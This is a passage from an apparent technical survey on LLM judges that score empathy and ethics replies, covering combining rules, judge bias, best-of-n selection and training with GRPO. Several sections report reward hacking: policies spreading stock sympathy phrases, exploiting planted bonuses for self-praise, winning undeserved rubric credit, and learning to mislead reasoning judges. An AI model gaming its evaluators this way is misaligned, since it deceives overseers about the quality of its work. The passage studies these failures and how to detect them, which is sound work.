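| Blunt | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.19 | No |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Candid | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.56 | Yes |

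The candid reply scores best under every rule. If the policy doesn't write it, the average favours the warm and blunt replies, the product gives all three remaining replies the same value, and the harmonic mean and the thresholds favour the middling one. The harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals) is the most sensitive to a weak score. For the warm reply, a small improvement in tension raises the average as much as the same improvement in empathy would. Compared with that improvement in empathy, it raises the product four times as much and the harmonic mean 16 times as much.

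The harmonic mean is also sensitive to scoring errors. A reply with a 0 on any quality gets a harmonic mean of 0, so one misjudged score can put it last. Constant leniency doesn't change the order of replies ranked by sum, but it can change their order by harmonic mean. If the judge adds 0.8 to every empathy score on the scale from 1 to 5, the blunt reply's harmonic mean rises to 0.66 and the middling reply's to only 0.63. Leniency also affects which replies pass a minimum threshold, and sometimes none do.

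Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, use a harmonic mean to train chatbots for empathy. GPT-4o-mini gives three scores: resonation (whether the model's private analysis understands the user), expression (how well the reply conveys this) and reception (how the user would probably feel on reading it). A fourth score covers general quality and marks down repetition and flattery. After rescaling all four from 1–5 to 0–1, the reward is

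3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception) + 0.5 · (quality − 1)

Empathy scores of 5, 5 and 2 become 1, 1 and 0.25. Their harmonic mean is 0.5, whereas a plain average would be 0.75. A quality score of 4 then subtracts 0.125. Because the quality term is added, very high empathy can still offset poor quality. A separate penalty subtracts 0.001 per token beyond 768, so 500 extra tokens lower the total as much as the worst possible quality score. Wang and colleagues removed the scores one at a time to see what each contributed, but they did not compare the harmonic mean with a plain average. Changing the quality weight from 0.5 to 0.1 or 1.0 barely changed their overall benchmark result.

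Two other recent papers also question plain sums. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a reply can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost points on easier ones, so it groups some criteria and gives credit only if a reply meets all those in the group. *MatrixReward* (2026) measures how close a reply's scores are to the best and worst values. In one set of replies, a weighted average ranked one reply above another, 0.670 to 0.623, but the distance method reversed their order.

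*From Structure to Validity* (2026), however, kept the criteria and judgments fixed and found that neither different weights nor hierarchical grouping consistently improved results. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. The choice of combining rule probably matters most when the scores conflict, as empathy and tension do in the woman's case, and least when there are many criteria that mostly agree.

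### Whether the terms are independent

A judge's score for one quality may partly reflect another. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models confuse moral, grammatical and economic value. The study used 17 sentences about acts ranging from very wrong to very good, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's moral and grammatical ratings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05, but the correlation was much higher for many open models, including Qwen2.5-7B (0.46) and Gemma 3 27B (0.40).

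Grammar ratings shifted with the moral content of a sentence, while moral ratings stayed close to people's and hardly reflected grammatical errors. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 for grammar to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in villages.

To test ratings of economic value, Cho and colleagues placed an object in the background of each act, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5-7B's price ratings correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings. When the researchers reversed the moral direction in its internal activations, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which suggests that moral content had been interfering. Some closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano, also showed the effect for price, but none did for grammar.

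The study did not test coherence, of which grammar is only one part. But a coherence judge with the same fault would give lower scores to well-written text about wrongdoing. If each extra point of tension lowers the coherence score by 0.2, the real weight on tension is wT + 0.2·wC. Scoring each quality with a separate prompt might not prevent this, because the models in the study were already rating one kind of value at a time.

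Asking for all the scores in one prompt can add a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. The model also writes the scores in sequence, so each can depend on the ones before it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges score one criterion at a time for this reason. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) cites earlier research in which a model's scores for one quality of a summary could track human ratings of another quality more closely than human ratings of the quality it was meant to score.

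A high correlation between two scores doesn't prove a halo, since good texts are often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly scores for different essay traits still correlated after a statistical adjustment. The median correlation for LLM judges was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two human raters' correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Halo was no worse in these judges than in the human raters, but it was still present. A developer can score the same replies with joint and separate prompts and check whether the terms correlate less when scored separately.

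Real correlations can also reverse the effect of a weight. In the example with spreads of 0.3, 0.05 and 1.2, suppose that warmer replies also tend to have more tension, with a correlation of 0.3, because comforting someone often means avoiding hard advice. The correlation between empathy and J is then (0.09 − 0.108) / (0.3 × 1.15), or about −0.05. Choosing the highest J would slightly lower empathy, although its weight is positive. This happens whenever the correlation between empathy and tension exceeds 0.25, which is empathy's spread divided by tension's.

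### EthicMind: empathy against ethical guidance

Deng and colleagues designed EthicMind to balance empathy and ethical guidance without any training. Before each reply, a language model assigns the conversation to one of six risk categories, describes the user's emotion in a few words and lists up to three rules of thumb, such as "It is wrong to ridicule victims". It then plans a strategy and writes the reply. For a moral dilemma, the starting strategies include setting out pros and cons and asking questions that clarify the user's values.

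EthicMind uses judge scores only to evaluate replies, not to choose them. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored whole dialogues for respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy, and specificity and engagement, with a separate prompt for each criterion. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four. With GPT-4o as both the chatbot and the judge, EthicMind raised the ethical guidance score from 6.83 to 7.31 and the empathy score from 6.99 to 7.35. Claude's scores also rose for both.

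Removing the rules of thumb shows the trade-off between the two qualities:

| Chatbot | Empathy, with rules | Empathy, without | Ethical guidance, with rules | Ethical guidance, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.31 | 7.46 | 6.67 | 5.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.45 | 7.64 | 7.03 | 6.58 |
| GPT-4o | 7.35 | 7.32 | 7.31 | 6.82 |

For both Llama models, the rules reduced empathy somewhat and increased ethical guidance. The unweighted average is higher with the rules. For Llama-3.3-70B, however, the version without rules would have the higher average if empathy counted about 1.8 times as much as each of the other scores.

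Three human annotators compared EthicMind with its underlying model. They preferred EthicMind in 70% of dialogues when the underlying model was GPT-4o and in 53% when it was Llama-3-8B, and their agreement was moderate. Because they gave only an overall preference, their judgments support the system but can't validate the separate scores or the equal weights.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

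The EthicMind scores are averages over 298 dialogues, and a judge can be good at comparing averages but poor at choosing a single reply. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 rated replies from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores when pooled over all prompts, but 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Its top choice was the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

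Pooled correlation can be high because prompts differ more than the replies to any one of them. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of two correlations:

pooled r = r between prompts · √(0.74 × 0.81) + r within prompts · √(0.26 × 0.19)

The within-prompt part of the pooled correlation is 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from GPT-5 giving higher scores on prompts that tend to get good replies. If it had ordered the replies to each prompt at random, the pooled correlation would still have been about 0.41.

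The choice of test material can inflate the figure further. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful reply to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the similar replies. Five other judges scored a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
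| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last column gives the judge's improvement over random choice as a percentage of the improvement that perfect choices would achieve. The best judge did well, so the weakness is not inherent in the method. But most of these replies came from different models or system prompts, whereas best-of-n usually draws them all from one policy. In a small test with replies from one policy, using 24 prompts and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and the improvement over random choice was only 2% of what was possible.

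Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because any adjustment that keeps higher scores higher also keeps the same order.

### What ties do

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of replies to the same prompt tied. For 99% of prompts, at least two replies shared the top score, and the program had to pick among them at random. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that ratings of single replies bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. (Ties cause trouble in repeated revision too, where a loop may be unable to tell whether a draft has improved.)

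A coarser scale makes ties more common. Landesberg kept the noise fixed and varied the number of levels. The share of the possible improvement achieved was 58% with continuous scores, 55% with 20 levels, 51% with 10 and 41% with 5. Empathy rubrics with whole-number scores from 1 to 5 have only five levels, the worst of these cases.

Averaging several runs breaks many ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per reply reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, and raised the accuracy of the choice from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two replies, and only when their scores were close, achieved nearly all of that gain, with 51.0% accuracy and 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

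Pairwise judging is less dependable. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which reply was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%, though 500 of the pairs were easy. But judges choosing among four replies did worse when they compared every pair than when they scored each reply separately. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 26% to 12% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5 fell from 80% to 69% on 40 prompts.

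### What choosing the best of eight is worth

Under simple assumptions, the within-prompt correlation gives the expected gain directly. Suppose that the true quality of replies to one message follows a normal distribution, the judge's errors are also normal, and there are no ties. Measure both quality and scores in standard deviations from their averages. If the within-prompt correlation is ρ, a reply with a score of s has an expected true quality of ρ·s. The highest of eight random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so

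expected gain from the best of eight = 1.42 · ρ

A correlation of 0.3 gives a gain of 0.43 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.85:

| Candidates | Average top score | Gain at ρ = 0.3 | Gain at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.06 |

The standard deviation here is that of ratings for replies to the same message. If it is 0.5 points for people's empathy ratings, the gain is about 0.2 points with the weaker judge and 0.4 with the better one. Adding candidates is a poor substitute for improving the judge. A judge with a correlation of 0.3 would need more than 250 candidates to match the gain from a judge with a correlation of 0.6 and eight candidates. Tied scores reduce these gains. GPT-5's within-prompt correlation of 0.27 should have produced 27% of the possible improvement, but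 it produced 21%.

By the same arithmetic, choosing the reply with the highest J from eight would lower the judge's tension score by 1.66 points on average, but raise the empathy score by only 0.10 and the coherence score by 0.003. This assumes equal weights and independent spreads of 0.3 for empathy, 0.05 for coherence and 1.2 for tension.

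## What happens when a model is trained against a judge

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged, so a judge's error can inflate the score only when one of the candidates happens to trigger it. During training, when an error inflates a reply's score, the policy update makes similar replies more likely at the next step, and the same error then inflates their scores too.

### One training step

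Most recent experiments use GRPO. The policy writes a group of replies to one message, usually 8 or 16, and the judge scores each of them. The algorithm then turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Finally, it adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the probability of tokens in replies with a positive advantage and lower it for tokens in replies with a negative advantage. A cap limits how far one update can move any token's probability.

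Suppose eight replies to the woman whose father got lost have J totals of 7, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1. The candid reply, with 7, has an advantage of +2. The warm and blunt replies, with 5, have an advantage of 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. The evasive and middling replies, with 4, have an advantage of −1. If the judge added 0.8 to every score, the advantages would stay the same, just as the choice of reply would in best-of-n selection.

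Many training runs also penalise distance from the starting model. They maximise

average score − λ · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the replies that the new policy writes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used groups of 16 replies and a λ of 0.01.

### How a small bias grows

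A bonus for one feature of a reply doesn't cancel the way general leniency does. Suppose the judge adds 0.1 points whenever a reply contains "that sounds exhausting". The policy initially uses the phrase in 2% of its replies, and the scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5. The advantage for replies with the phrase is then 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 higher on average.

In an idealised version of training, each step multiplies a reply's probability by exp(0.05 × advantage) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds of the phrase grow by about 1% per step:

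| Step | Replies with the phrase | Rise in the average score due to the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.01 |
| 400 | 53% | 0.05 |
| 600 | 89% | 0.09 |

A rare phrase comes to appear in nearly every output, while the average score rises by less than a tenth of a point. Anyone tracking only the score would probably miss the change in wording.

The growth can be faster than this, because replies tend to become more alike during training, which shrinks the standard deviation of their scores. If seven of eight replies get exactly 5 and the one with the phrase gets 5.1, its advantage is 2.6, the same as with a bonus of 2 points. The KL penalty does little to prevent this at the usual strength. With raw scores as the reward and a λ of 0.01, the odds of the phrase can rise by a factor of about 22,000, according to the exp(b/λ) formula from the discussion of self-preference.

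However, a policy can exploit only the errors that its own replies trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that graded mathematics answers and sometimes accepted empty or meaningless ones as correct. For each type of bad answer, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs. The type with the highest product came first in all 12, while the type that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

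On its own, the policy produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 attempts. Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training, and runs without them showed no exploitation within 300 steps. So a judge's strangest errors may do no harm for a long time. Stock phrases of sympathy are a more likely problem because ordinary replies already contain them.

### The rise and fall of true quality

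Researchers had long noticed that optimising a score too far could make a model worse, but measuring the effect closely with human ratings was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large reward model, a network that outputs a score for a reply. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" models to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model's replies against a proxy's score, using the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

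True quality rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true quality followed these curves:

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with values up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. A KL penalty made the policy settle earlier but did not raise the true quality at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early.

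Random error can't explain the fall. If true quality and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, and further optimisation still helps. Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the replies change. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Longer answers may well be better among ordinary replies, but optimisation can push length far past the point where that holds. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary replies is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on the replies that training produces.

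*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) works out how much optimisation a proxy's training data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. A prompted judge has no such training set, so the formula can't give a safe value of K for it.

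### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, decided in advance what the judge would get wrong. Their reward was

reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

A second judge set the bonus to 1 if it detected a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the reply itself and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B separately with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and the medical conversations in HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs:

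| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Early odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

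Training with the clean judge alone gave benchmark scores of 33.3 for instructions and 47.4 for medical conversations. Every hacked policy scored lower, and those from the self-praise runs scored below even the untrained model (31.7 and 42.8).

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is the odds of the feature among good replies divided by its odds among the others. On both tasks, hacking began sooner when this ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the clean score also reinforces a feature that tends to accompany good replies. If so, stock phrases of sympathy would be a risk for empathy rewards, since good supportive replies often contain them.

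The planted biases were large. The smallest bonus Wang and colleagues tried was 0.3, and they counted a clean score above 0.5 as success. The experiment shows that a policy will find and exploit a strong bias, but the case for very small biases still depends on the arithmetic. In the two runs without hacking, the rewarded feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover in time.

### Undeserved credit and missing criteria

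Mahmoud and colleagues studied the errors that real judges make. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but was not used in training. The weaker of the two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in each subject.

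The criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit were checked every 25 steps. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share for which all three panel members rejected that credit rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

A separate grader, GPT-4.1, scored the medical policies on HealthBench. With the weaker training judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Reward hacking therefore reversed only part of the weaker-judge policy's gain.

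The judges' most common error was giving full credit for half of a requirement. If a criterion required a reply to the woman to mention the danger to other drivers and suggest a driving assessment, a reply that did only one might pass. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria should help with either judge.

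Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model's medical replies with those of the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while the same kinds of judge without the rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy like this:

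| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubric's weight was on what a reply should contain, and less than 9% was on what it should avoid. The average reply grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The size of this reversal depends partly on the second prompt, which instructed the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. This favoured the starting model's style. No people compared the replies, and on HealthBench prompts the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Still, the omission is easy to repeat, and the three-term objective does not directly penalise length or false statements, such as a wrong claim about when a doctor must report an unsafe driver.

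### Whether a reasoning judge is a better target

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

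On a fixed set of replies, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters and a reasoning judge with 4 billion agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about equally well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 and 0.86). But the two kinds of judge had very different effects in training. All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up hacking the reward severely, getting high scores from the training judge while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither a KL penalty nor a rubric for each prompt prevented it.

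The policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving by GPT-OSS-120B's scores, but when the researchers read the replies, they found that some policies had learned to mislead the judge instead of answering well. The same behaviour misled GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark with a different prompt and format. A policy built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.6% for creative writing on that benchmark, ahead of several far more capable models.

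In Liu and colleagues' study, high agreement on fixed texts did not predict which judge would remain reliable in training. A high score from a second judge, another common check, did not establish that the replies were good. The second judge had been used to train the first, so the two probably shared weaknesses.

### What Rubrics as Rewards gained

Training against a judge can produce worthwhile gains. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini then scored 16 replies per question, and the researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on the scores. In the most successful version, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall rating.

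The comparison policy learned from GPT-4o-mini's overall ratings, which were given without any criteria. Adding criteria raised scores over that policy's by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both runs used the same policy model, judge and algorithm, so the gain came from giving the judge criteria.

That was more than a better format, because the models that wrote the criteria had seen reference answers. A further experiment, which trained on HealthBench questions, helps to separate the two:

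| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and reply only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Combining a reference answer with criteria worked best. A reference answer alone achieved about two-thirds of the full improvement, as did criteria written without a reference answer.

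The HealthBench comparison doesn't show how people would rate the replies. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from replies that suit its scoring. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so it gives more independent evidence, but the gain there was much smaller.

Later work suggests that using the same judge for training and scoring does not fully explain the gains. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, repeated the training with five different judges and again scored the results with GPT-4o-mini. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the untrained model scored 0.266, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini scored 0.296, and the one trained against DeepSeek-V3.1 scored higher still, at 0.317.

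Training with GPT-4o-mini also more than doubled the average length of the replies, from 1,610 to 3,869 characters. An explicit length penalty reduced the average to 1,815 and raised the examiner's score to 0.314, so at least some of the extra length had not improved the score.

*Judging the Judges* also tested combined rewards on the English-language part of HealthBench. A policy trained on the average of two judges' scores reached 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 reached by training with each judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the algorithm assigned zero advantage to the roughly 5% of replies on which the judges strongly disagreed. This is only a small gain over the best single judge, but disagreement between judges seems to be a useful sign that a score is unsafe to train on.

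### Checks during training

A developer can't detect reward hacking from the training judge's score alone, because that score rises whether or not the replies improve. The developer also needs a reference judge whose scores aren't used as rewards, preferably from a different model family than the policy and the training judge, so that self-preference doesn't distort both scores in the same way.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model using rewards from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per token, score the model's replies to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

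A change in the gap between the training judge's scores and a reference judge's scores is a warning sign. The size of the gap means little because one judge may be stricter, but a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. This check misses errors that both judges share, and it can raise a false alarm if the reference judge gives lower scores to a harmless new style.

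Yang and colleagues also tried a partial remedy: ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step so that no criterion always earned a reward. Ignoring about half the rubric raised the average reference score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. But the ordinary runs had peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, so stopping them at their peak would have raised the final scores more than the remedy did.

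A stopping rule has to allow for noise. Suppose a developer scores replies to the same 300 messages at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), and the change per message has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% margin on the average change is then 1.96 × 0.25 / √300, or about 0.03. A fall of 0.015, like the one on HealthBench, would be too small to distinguish from noise, and would be barely detectable even with 1,000 messages. A safer rule is to stop when the reference score has not reached a new best for several checks in a row while the training score keeps rising, and then return to the checkpoint with the best reference score.

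The reference judge should score the replies once with the training rubric and once with a general prompt. If the reference judge's score under the rubric falls while the training judge's rises, the training judge is probably giving undeserved credit. If the reference judge's score rises under the rubric but falls under the general prompt, the rubric may be leaving something out.

Two methods that need fewer resources can give warning between these checks. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much the probability the policy assigned to a rubric-guided reply fell when the rubric was left out of its prompt. This gap closed as the policy improved, and its trend correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent look for hacking in saved replies and training scores, without access to the clean scores. In the six hacked runs, its estimate of when hacking began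 was off by 20 steps on average.

Human ratings are still necessary, and one round before training isn't enough, because the replies change. A developer can collect replies to the same messages from several checkpoints, mix them and have people rate them without knowing which checkpoint each came from. An invented run might give these average empathy scores:

| Checkpoint | Training judge | People | Leniency |
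|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.8 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
| Step 200 | 4.3 | 3.5 | +0.8 |
| Step 400 | 4.8 | 3.2 | +1.6 |

Up to step 200, the judge overrates the replies, but they do improve. By step 400, it overrates them by twice as much and people like them less, so the developer should go back to step 200 or an unrated checkpoint near it. The raters should also read some of the highest-scoring replies in full, which is how the researchers found the misleading ones that GPT-OSS-120B had approved.

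## What models learn when trained on empathy and ethics scores

By 2022, developers were training models on AI judgments of harmfulness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a written principle and two replies to a harmful request, and asked it which reply was less harmful. They used its choices to train a preference model, whose score became the reward for training the final model. People still judged helpfulness. The method made the final model less harmful, but over-trained models added stock reassurances to most of their replies to harmful requests, telling users that they were valid, valued and cared for. These phrases probably spread the same way as "that sounds exhausting" in the worked example of a small bias.

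### Rewards for moral reasoning

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 train a model on scores for moral reasoning, and none seems to use ethical tension as a reward or a penalty. The closest is *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026), which uses the expert criteria from *MoReBench*. GPT-5 was too slow and expensive to score every training reply, so the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to reproduce its scores. The policy therefore learns from approximations of GPT-5's scores, which agreed only imperfectly with the experts' to begin with.

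*MoralReason* (2025) instead rewards a model for decisions that follow a chosen ethical framework. Training towards utilitarianism reduced the model's scores for deontology and virtue ethics almost to zero (0.014 and 0.022). The method also worked for deontology, but less well for virtue ethics. This kind of reward teaches a model to take one side consistently, which is different from teaching it to recognise a conflict.

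In the other two studies, the policy judges its own answers. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) has the policy decide whether an answer meets the dataset's ethical criteria, and compares the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no":

reward = +2.5 if the log-odds of "yes" are at least 1
reward = −1 if they are −0.5 or lower
reward = −0.5 otherwise

If "yes" and "no" are the only options, log-odds of 1 correspond to a 73% probability of "yes". A small drop in the judge's probability of "yes", from 73% to 72%, can therefore turn the full reward into a penalty.

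*Consistency Is Not Validity* describes a small Gemma model that argues each dilemma from an assigned ethical framework, compares its own arguments in pairs and is trained on the results. The model's ratings of argument quality resembled those of human annotators, but training on them made it more decisive and easier to sway. The study concludes that optimisation can make a model's judgments more consistent without improving them.

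### A simulated user's mood as the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the judge with a simulated user. DeepSeek-V3 plays a person with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model being trained, the simulator reasons about how the reply made that person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and answers in character. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and stops early if the score falls to zero. The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100.

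The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and its training set contained 500 scenarios. Wang and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, an older training algorithm, and tested each with and without private reasoning before every reply. The table gives the average final emotion score in test conversations:

| Training | Reasoning before replies | Emotion score | Conversations ending below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.3 | 76% |
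| PPO | No | 61.7 | 23% |
| PPO | Yes | 79.2 | 9% |
| GRPO | No | 68.3 | 10% |
| GRPO | Yes | 72.0 | 10% |

The best policy came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4, and lost only about one point on a mathematics test. During training, its replies moved from well below zero to +4.08 on a scale from −5 (offering solutions) to +5 (offering empathy). Praise and deep empathy became more common, while advice remained rare.

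Wang and colleagues argue that this reward resists hacking. The simulator derives each change in emotion from written reasoning about the user's personality, goal and history. People can inspect this reasoning, whereas a trained reward model gives only a number. A varied set of users should also stop the policy from exploiting one common preference. The PPO policy with reasoning wrote longer replies only after its emotion scores had risen, so the extra length does not explain the gain.

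The first argument is weaker than the name "verifiable emotion rewards" suggests, because a program can't check a simulated feeling as it can a mathematical answer. The feeling is a language model's judgement, even when it comes with a careful explanation. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the users in both training and testing, so the test scores may partly reflect how well the replies suit that simulator.

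Policies trained without the reasoning step drifted towards generic replies such as "I'm here for you", much like the reassurances in *Constitutional AI*. Training with a stricter simulator, which accepted the policy's approach 33% of the time instead of 52%, did not help. The best policy trained this way scored 66.4 on the ordinary test, and it also did worse than the original policy on a test that used the stricter simulator. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict simulator gives too little useful feedback early in training.

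### Results from PERM and Echo-N1

PERM, the reward that takes a harmonic mean of three empathy scores, comes from a different team. Its developers, Wang and colleagues, trained the same Qwen model on 3,000 conversations and tested it on EQ-Bench 3, where a language model judges emotional intelligence in difficult social situations. They also tested the published RLVER model:

| Model | EQ-Bench 3 score, out of 100 |
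|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.1 |
| Best of eight runs, untrained | 61.6 |
| RLVER | 61.8 |
| Trained with a general reward model | 62.3 |
| PERM | 66.6 |

RLVER raised the emotion score from its own simulator nearly sixfold but gained only 1.7 points on this benchmark. PERM's gain of 6.5 points is more convincing because neither PERM's training data nor its reward came from the benchmark.

Removing only the score for understanding the user lowered PERM's total to 62.3. Removing only the score for general quality, which penalises flattery and repetition, lowered the total to 64.9 but raised the benchmark's ratings for warmth and demonstrated empathy. A developer who looked only at those two ratings would have thought the reward was better without the general quality score.

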